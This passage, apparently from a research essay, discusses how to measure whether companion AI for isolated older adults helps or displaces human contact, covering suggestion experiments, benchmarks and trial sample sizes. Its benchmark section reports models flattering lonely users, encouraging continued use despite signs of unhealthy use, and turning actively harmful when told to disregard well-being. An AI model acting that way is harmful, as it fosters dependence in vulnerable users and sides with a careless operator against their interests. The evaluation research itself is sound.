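β(s) = E[Y | I = 1, A = 1, S = s] − E[Y | I = 1, A = 0, S = s]

where E means the average. In words, it is the share of available moments followed by contact when the machine made a suggestion, minus the share when it did not. The coin toss makes the two sets of moments alike on average. Her Sunday calls will follow suggestions and silences equally often, so they cancel out.

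Suppose 200 users are each available 20 times in a month, giving 4,000 moments. The machine makes a suggestion at 2,000 of them, and contact follows 840 times, or 42%. It stays silent at the other 2,000, and contact follows 760 times, or 38%. The estimate of β is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 7 if the moments are independent. The machine would have to make 25 suggestions to produce one extra day with human contact. Some users would find that acceptable, and others would unplug the machine well before the 25th suggestion.

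This method also avoids a mistake that a robot like ElliQ could make by learning from refusals, because a person's answer to a suggestion is a poor guide to β. A woman may say "not now" at ten and ring her daughter at four because of the suggestion, or she may say "good idea" when she was about to ring anyway.

The software cannot learn quickly about one person, though. With 20 moments a month, the margin of error on a single user's estimate would be more than 40 percentage points, and narrowing it to 4 points would take about ten years. The software would have to start with what it has learned from other users and adjust slowly, so a woman who differs from most of them would get suggestions that suit somebody else. It would be faster to ask her when she would like to hear about the choir.

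If as few as 4 in every 100 users falsely claimed to have called someone after a suggestion, they could account for the whole effect in this example. The machine should ask about contact in the same words whether or not it has made a suggestion. With the user's permission, researchers could also check some answers against call records.

The closest real example is HeartSteps, an exercise trial that Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019. A phone app randomly sent activity suggestions to 44 adults up to five times a day for six weeks. At first, a suggestion increased people's steps over the next half hour by 66%. The effect faded, and the average increase over the six weeks was 14%, which could have been due to chance. Contact suggestions might fade just as fast. If they did, a company that ran the experiment for two weeks and then fixed its settings would keep making suggestions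 after they had stopped working.

The effect should not be the only condition for making a suggestion. The machine could make one only when

C = 1, R = 0 and estimated β(s) > c

Here C = 1 means that the user currently consents to suggestions, R is the number of suggestions she has refused in the past week, and c is the smallest benefit that justifies interrupting her. Consent and refusals are fixed limits rather than penalties within the reward, so no predicted benefit can override them. If each refusal only subtracted from the reward, the machine would still press her whenever a call was likely enough to make up for the loss.

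Because of these limits, users who often refuse suggestions will contribute little data, so the estimate will mostly describe people who don't mind them. That is acceptable, since the machine should only make suggestions to those people. Users would also have to know that the machine sometimes stays silent at random, and it should still place any call they ask for. An extra call tomorrow is only a first result, because it may not leave the user less lonely next year.

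### How researchers test models for this

INTIMA, a test that Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite published in 2025, uses 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companions. In the prompts, users express attachment, loneliness and similar feelings. Graders decide whether each reply reinforces companionship, for instance by flattering the user or encouraging her to stay, or maintains boundaries, for instance by referring her to other people. All the models tested, which came from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

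That does not necessarily mean they discouraged other relationships. A warm reply to a lonely person can count as reinforcing companionship even if it does no harm, and the Model Spec's approved reply to loneliness is also warm and does not suggest human contact. Training a model to score well on boundaries could produce the kind of redirection that hurt several of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed.

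HumaneBench, released by Building Humane Technology in November 2025, tests models on 800 scenarios under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to put the user's well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. Most models did reasonably well by default, though nearly all encouraged further use when a user already showed signs of unhealthy use. When told to disregard well-being, about two-thirds became actively harmful.

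This last result matters most for companion AI because the company that makes a companion writes its instructions. A rule that the model's developer has trained in firmly could protect an older user from a careless or greedy companion company, which is the purpose of making "Respect real-world ties" a root-level rule. HumaneBench suggests that in late 2025 most developers' training failed against even a simple instruction, though newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

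Other tests check models against their developers' own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) examined 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It used each developer's own models as judges, on the reasonable view that a model should at least satisfy its own developer's grader. But if the model and the grader have both learned that mentioning friends is always good, the grader will approve responses that nag the user about seeing friends.

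In March 2026 OpenAI released its own similar evaluation set, Model Spec Evals, and reported that its newer models complied better with its Model Spec. OpenAI thinks most of the improvement is real and a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. The set covers as much of the Spec as possible with a few examples for each rule, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how a model treats one lonely user over several months.

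None of these tests is built around older people who live alone. A developer could easily fill some of that gap by giving a model the same remark, "I've spoken to nobody all week", from users who say they are 24, 52 and 82, with fifty conversations for each age. If the model suggests contact to the oldest user far more often, it has probably learned a stereotype. In a second version, the user could add that she enjoys the peace, and a good model would not push her toward contact. In a third, she could say that she can no longer hear on the phone, and a good model would ask about her hearing.

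The test should also continue after the user refuses. In a simulated month, she could turn down a suggested call on the first day, mention her daughter fondly on the tenth and say goodnight early on the twentieth. Graders would check how often the model repeated the refused suggestion, whether it offered to place a call when she brought up her daughter, and whether it let her go to bed.

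## Measuring whether a companion has helped

Tests like these can show whether a model nags or clings, but not whether an older person is better off living with it. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (forthcoming in 2027), Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues look back on more than eight years of research with over 100 participants. They at first judged talking devices mainly by how much people used them, but now think this measure often misled them.

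### When more use means more failure

In the early studies, researchers installed Google Home speakers for ten weeks in the homes of 26 pairs, each an older person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. The researchers logged 9,328 interactions and compared each round of the study with the previous one by the number of interactions. They counted heavy use by the care partner as success for the person with impairment, even if that person never spoke to the speaker.

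Some of the speaker's heavier users were unhappy. It understood only a limited set of commands. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, it replied, "I don't know how to help with that." Each failed attempt counted as another interaction.

Seven pairs also tried a medication reminder over 20 weeks. When the speaker told people to take their pills, they asked questions such as "Are you sure I have not taken it?" The speaker could not explain its reminders, so they repeated themselves, rephrased or described their pill boxes. About 38% of all user interactions came from misunderstandings like these. Fixing all of them would have improved the service but reduced use by more than a third.

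The team's current study uses Robin, a companion based on a language model, in an assisted living community. Robin checks in twice a day, at times the resident chooses, with news such as the weather and the day's activities. One new participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" A resident who only listens may have everything she needs, but the log looks the same as if she had been out of the room.

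The team has therefore changed how it judges success. After the reminder study, the researchers looked at whether people understood the device and whether it served their goals. They now interview participants every week. Participants talk about relief, companionship, trust and independence, and never about usage counts. The team recommends giving more weight to what users say than to usage figures.

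Interviews are a good way to find out what matters to people, but they don't reliably show whether a companion AI has displaced human contact. A woman may sincerely describe relief and companionship without noticing that she rings her daughter less than she did a year ago. She also cannot know how she would have felt without the AI.

### What studies usually measure

*AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults* (Kim, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies and sorts their outcomes into four groups. The most common group covers feelings of connection, especially loneliness. Twelve studies reported less loneliness or perceived isolation, while eight found no significant change or mixed results. The other groups cover interaction and engagement, mood and quality of life, and wider effects such as relatives' peace of mind.

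The interaction group combines conversations with the AI and conversations with people. If a woman talks to a robot for an extra hour a day and to her daughter for half an hour less, her total interaction rises by half an hour. A study that reported only the total would record this displacement of human contact as a benefit.

As Kim and colleagues describe them, none of the four groups includes emotional dependence, pressure from the machine or the effects of taking it away. Only five of the studies had more than 100 participants, and 70% gave people the technology for eight weeks or less. In all 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, the people who assessed outcomes knew who had used the machine.

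### What each measure catches and misses

**Loneliness scores** measure distress that only the person can report, but the choice of questionnaire can change the result. The two scales used in the Texas trial of phone calls gave different results. Kahlon and colleagues suggest this may be because the UCLA scale is more about how people feel and the De Jong Gierveld scale is more about how they think. Researchers should therefore name their main scale before they see any results. They also need participants who are lonely enough to improve. In *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, Rebola and Malle (2021) gave 19 people a robotic pet for six months, but the participants reported little loneliness at the start, and it had not fallen by the end.

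**Network size**, as the LSNS-6 measures it, would catch a friend who drifts away but not a daughter who rings less often than before.

**Logged calls and visits** fill that gap. Phone records do not depend on memory, although visits need a diary or a regular question. Researchers should also record who made each call, because the total stays the same if a user makes five more calls a month and her daughter makes five fewer. In one study summarised in *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques*, lonelier people received fewer calls but did not make more. The loneliest participant received 40% as many as the least lonely. A companion that dials for its user increases outgoing calls, which may not help as much as hearing from someone who chose to ring.

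*Association between social asymmetry and depression in older adults* groups older people by whether they mainly make calls, mainly receive them or do both about equally. For a woman who mainly receives calls, prompting her daughter to call may be more useful than prompting her, if both agree.

**Reports from the other person** can show whether a call was a pleasure or a duty, and whether relatives have changed their own habits. A daughter might say that she visits less because her mother has the robot. Researchers often count relatives' reassurance as a benefit, but it could also be how the robot starts to replace their visits. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) warns that robots may make in-person visits less frequent or less necessary in some cases. This measure requires the older person's consent and can't be used if they have no relative or friend to ask.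 A daughter who feels guilty may also overstate how often she calls.

**Emotional dependence** separates a pleasant habit from one that is hard to control. The Guangzhou survey uses four statements to assess it, including "I feel emotionally unsettled when the AI application I usually talk to is unavailable". Chen and colleagues found that people answered the four consistently (Cronbach's alpha 0.85), but this does not prove that the statements measure harmful dependence. People without an AI cannot answer them. Researchers could reword them for people who receive calls from a volunteer, but it is normal to feel unsettled when a friend stops ringing.

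Researchers should ask separately about **felt pressure**, because a suggestion can lead to a call that the user resents. An interviewer could ask, "In the past week, did it make you feel you ought to contact someone when you didn't want to?" and "Did you ever hide that you had been alone?" The companion should not ask these questions itself. Researchers also need to ask people who left the study, since some may have left because they found the pressure unbearable.

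A user's wish to keep a companion robot is a weaker measure of whether it has helped than it seems. In the 18-month study by Nagata and colleagues, four of the five women wanted to keep theirs, and ratings of its usability mostly held up. Yet participants and carers often complained of slow, repetitive or irrelevant replies. The women valued simple things such as greetings and being told the date. A company could mistake their wish for evidence of deep companionship.

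Withdrawing the companion can show whether its effects last. If the user's loneliness stays low afterwards, she may have gained new habits or relationships. If her loneliness returns to its old level, the companion relieved it only while she had it. If it rises above that level, she may have become dependent on the companion or lost touch with people while using it.

Taking a companion away can also hurt people. Hung and colleagues studied residents with dementia in Canadian care homes whose relatives visited them through a telepresence robot, a video screen on wheels. When the robot was taken away, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." Another was unconcerned, because he could ring his family on the phone beside his bed. The first resident had lost a way of seeing people as well as the robot, so before researchers remove a companion, they should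 find out what else the person will lose with it.

### Judging mixed results

These measures will often conflict, and people with different ethical views will judge the same results differently. The table compares three views: that only the user's feelings matter, that her informed choice should decide, and Sparrow's view that people need recognition from others and a robot cannot give it.

| Result | Her feelings | Her informed choice | Sparrow's view |
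|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness down, contact unchanged | Success | Success if this is the company she wanted | Relief, but no more recognition from people than before |
| Loneliness down, contact down | Success while it lasts | Acceptable if she chose it knowing that friendships can lapse | Harm, however content she is |
| Loneliness unchanged, contact up | No clear benefit | Success if she wanted more contact | A gain if people treat her with respect |
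| Loneliness down, contact up, felt pressure high | Success, minus the annoyance | Wrong if she had asked the machine to stop | A gain in contact, achieved disrespectfully |
| Loneliness down, then above its starting level after withdrawal | Depends on how long each period lasts | Harm unless she knew and accepted the risk | Harm if she lost touch with people meanwhile |

Jecker would judge the first result more generously than Sparrow if the user has nobody else.

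The views disagree most about the second result. A trial cannot show which view is right, but it can establish facts that some of them depend on. If participants' human contact had fallen, researchers could show them a simple record of the change and ask whether they had noticed and whether they minded. This would distinguish a woman who says "I was tired of those lunches" from one who is shocked by the change.

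The average can also stay the same while some people gain contact and others lose it. In the Tokyo trial, Murayama and Takase found that monthly contacts in the group without a robot varied from one questionnaire to the next with a standard deviation of 14, so one person's loss of ten contacts is weak evidence that the robot had an effect. Researchers should instead compare the proportion of people with large losses in each group.

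### A trial with four arms

No trial described so far compares a companion AI that suggests human contact with an identical one that does not. A trial could do so by randomly assigning lonely people who live alone to one of four arms:

1. **Companion without suggestions.** The AI talks, reminds and places any call the user requests, but never proposes contact.
2. **Companion with suggestions.** The same AI also offers to arrange contact and occasionally suggests it, and it accepts a refusal.
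3. **Human calls.** A trained volunteer rings at times the person chooses.
4. **Usual care.** People keep their existing services and can choose a companion or calls when the trial ends.

Comparing the first arm with usual care would show whether the machine relieves loneliness and whether it displaces human contact. Comparing the first two arms would isolate the effect of the suggestions. The human calls would show how the machine compares with a realistic alternative. They would also help check the trial itself, because if even they did not reduce loneliness, the questionnaire or the choice of participants might be at fault.

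Participants in every arm should receive the same number of research visits, because a technician who comes to fix a robot also provides human contact. As in the Texas trial, interviewers should not know which arm each participant is in, although participants may reveal it.

Every participant would have to agree to be assigned to any of the four arms. That would exclude the 82-year-old woman once she has asked for no suggestions, so the results could not justify overriding her request.

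### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two arms, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ difference)² ≈ 15.7 × (SD ÷ difference)²

where SD is the standard deviation. Murayama and Takase planned for a difference of 7 points on the UCLA scale and an SD of 10, based on an earlier trial of the robot seal PARO. That gives 15.7 × (10 ÷ 7)², or about 32 people per arm. They raised this to 36 to allow for dropout.

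The difference was only 3.1 points, and a trial comparing final scores would need about 163 people per arm to detect it. Comparing how much each person changed requires fewer people, because someone who starts out lonelier than average usually stays that way. In the Tokyo trial, these changes had standard deviations of 6.3 with the robot and 4.7 without it. Assuming a slightly cautious standard deviation of 6, a trial comparing changes would need about 59 people per arm.

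| What the trial should detect | SD | People per arm | Allowing for 15% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points, final scores | 10 | 32 | 38 |
| 3.1 points, final scores | 10 | 163 | 192 |
| 3.1 points, change over a month | 6 | 59 | 70 |
| 3.1 points, change over a longer period | 9 | 132 | 156 |
| 4 contacts a month, change | 16 | 251 | 296 |

Fifty-nine people per arm is probably too few for a long trial. An SD of 6 for the changes in score implies a correlation of 0.82 between people's first and last scores, which is plausible over four weeks. Over a year, people fall ill, move or lose friends, so the correlation should weaken. If it is 0.6, the value Kahlon and colleagues assumed when planning their trial, the SD of the changes rises to about 9 and the trial needs 132 people per arm.

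The true effect may also be smaller than 3.1 points, since small trials are more likely to reach statistical significance when chance exaggerates the effect. Researchers would need about 318 people per arm to detect a 2-point effect over a year.

Human contact is even harder to study. Assuming the same variation as in the Tokyo trial, a study would need about 251 people per arm to detect the loss of one contact a week (last row of the table). That is more than four times the smallest estimate for detecting a 3.1-point difference in loneliness. A trial with 59 people per arm could therefore show that a companion relieves loneliness but easily miss that it also leads users to have one fewer phone call a week. Averaging several months of call records would reduce the random variation and the number of people needed.

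Allowing for dropout, the trial would need 296 people in each of four arms, or 1,184 in total. This is large but realistic. *Connecting older adults through multi-level programmes for alleviating loneliness*, the plan for another Hong Kong trial, calls for 1,344 people, with 336 in each arm. If each volunteer looked after seven or eight people, as in Texas, the human-calls arm would need about 40 callers.

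Even this trial might be too small to detect the effect of suggestions on contact. In the earlier invented example, 25 suggestions produced one extra day with human contact. At one suggestion a day, that is roughly 1.2 extra days with contact a month, and detecting that difference between two arms would take about 2,800 people in each. Researchers could instead randomise the daily suggestions within the second arm to measure their immediate effect, and compare the arms to look for larger effects that build up over a year.

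They should also choose their main comparison in advance. Kahlon and colleagues halved their significance threshold because they had two main outcomes. Dividing the threshold by three, for three main comparisons, would add about a third to every number in the table.

Murayama and Takase's later analysis suggested that people with less contact benefit more. To check this, researchers could balance the trial arms by participants' contact at the start, but detecting a 3.1-point difference in benefit between the half with less contact and the half with more takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 3.1 points.

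### Duration and dropout

The eight trials that Gou and colleagues reviewed lasted between 2 and 12 weeks. Trials this short may capture people's enjoyment of a new machine but miss a later loss of friendships. Kim and colleagues describe a Korean study of the companion robot Hyodol in which depression and health-related quality of life had improved after three months. The improvement had disappeared by six months, which a three-month trial would not have shown.

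A year-long trial would cover every season and give relatives time to change their habits. Researchers could interview participants at the start and after one, three, six and twelve months. Volunteers from the companion arms could then give up the companion for two weeks, much as Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up ChatGPT, and would have a person to ring if they felt worse. Leaving this break until the end would keep it from affecting the other results.

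Dropout could easily distort the findings. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in the group that gets suggestions become 4 points less lonely, while the other 20 hate the suggestions, become 2 points lonelier and leave. Loneliness falls by an average of 4 points among those who remain, but by only 2.8 points among all 100. Researchers should therefore try to interview everyone at the end, including people who unplugged the machine in the first week. In the Texas trial, 13 of the 120 people assigned to calls were missing from the final results, compared with 1 of the 120 in the control group.

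Volunteer callers drop out as well. *Using information and communication technology learnings to alleviate social isolation* describes a trial of weekly befriending calls that found no difference in loneliness, but so many volunteers left that many older people did not receive regular calls. A four-arm trial would need reserve callers and a record of the calls made. Otherwise, the machine might appear to be as good as a person when many of the human calls had not taken place.

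### Participants with cognitive impairment

The Tokyo and Texas trials excluded people with cognitive impairment, and the new Hong Kong plan does too. This makes consent and questionnaires simpler, but it leaves out people for whom a companion AI may be both most useful and most dangerous. Adding a few of them to the main trial would not help much, because the average result would mostly reflect everyone else.

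A separate trial would be better, although researchers have little evidence on how large it should be. *Personalized robotic interventions for apathy in dementia*, a trial plan, aims for about 25 people per arm because its researchers found no reliable effect size to use. At that size, a loneliness trial could detect only differences of about 8 points or more on the UCLA scale, assuming a standard deviation of 10. Such a trial could test whether the procedures work, but a null result would not show that the companion had failed.

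The measures would also have to change. Someone who forgets a call within an hour cannot say how often her daughter rang last month, so phone records and her daughter's diary would matter more. An interviewer could ask her at several times of day how she feels now, and ask soon after the companion makes a suggestion whether she felt pressured by it. Her own answers should still count separately from her daughter's. Otherwise the researchers could repeat the mistake of the early Google Home studies by treating a relative's satisfaction as hers.

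If a participant may forget that she is in a study or that she can leave it, researchers should discuss consent with her repeatedly. Taking the companion away as part of the study is harder to justify if she may not understand why it has gone. Researchers could instead learn from unavoidable interruptions such as repairs. Before the trial starts, they should arrange for her to keep the companion afterwards if she still wants it.
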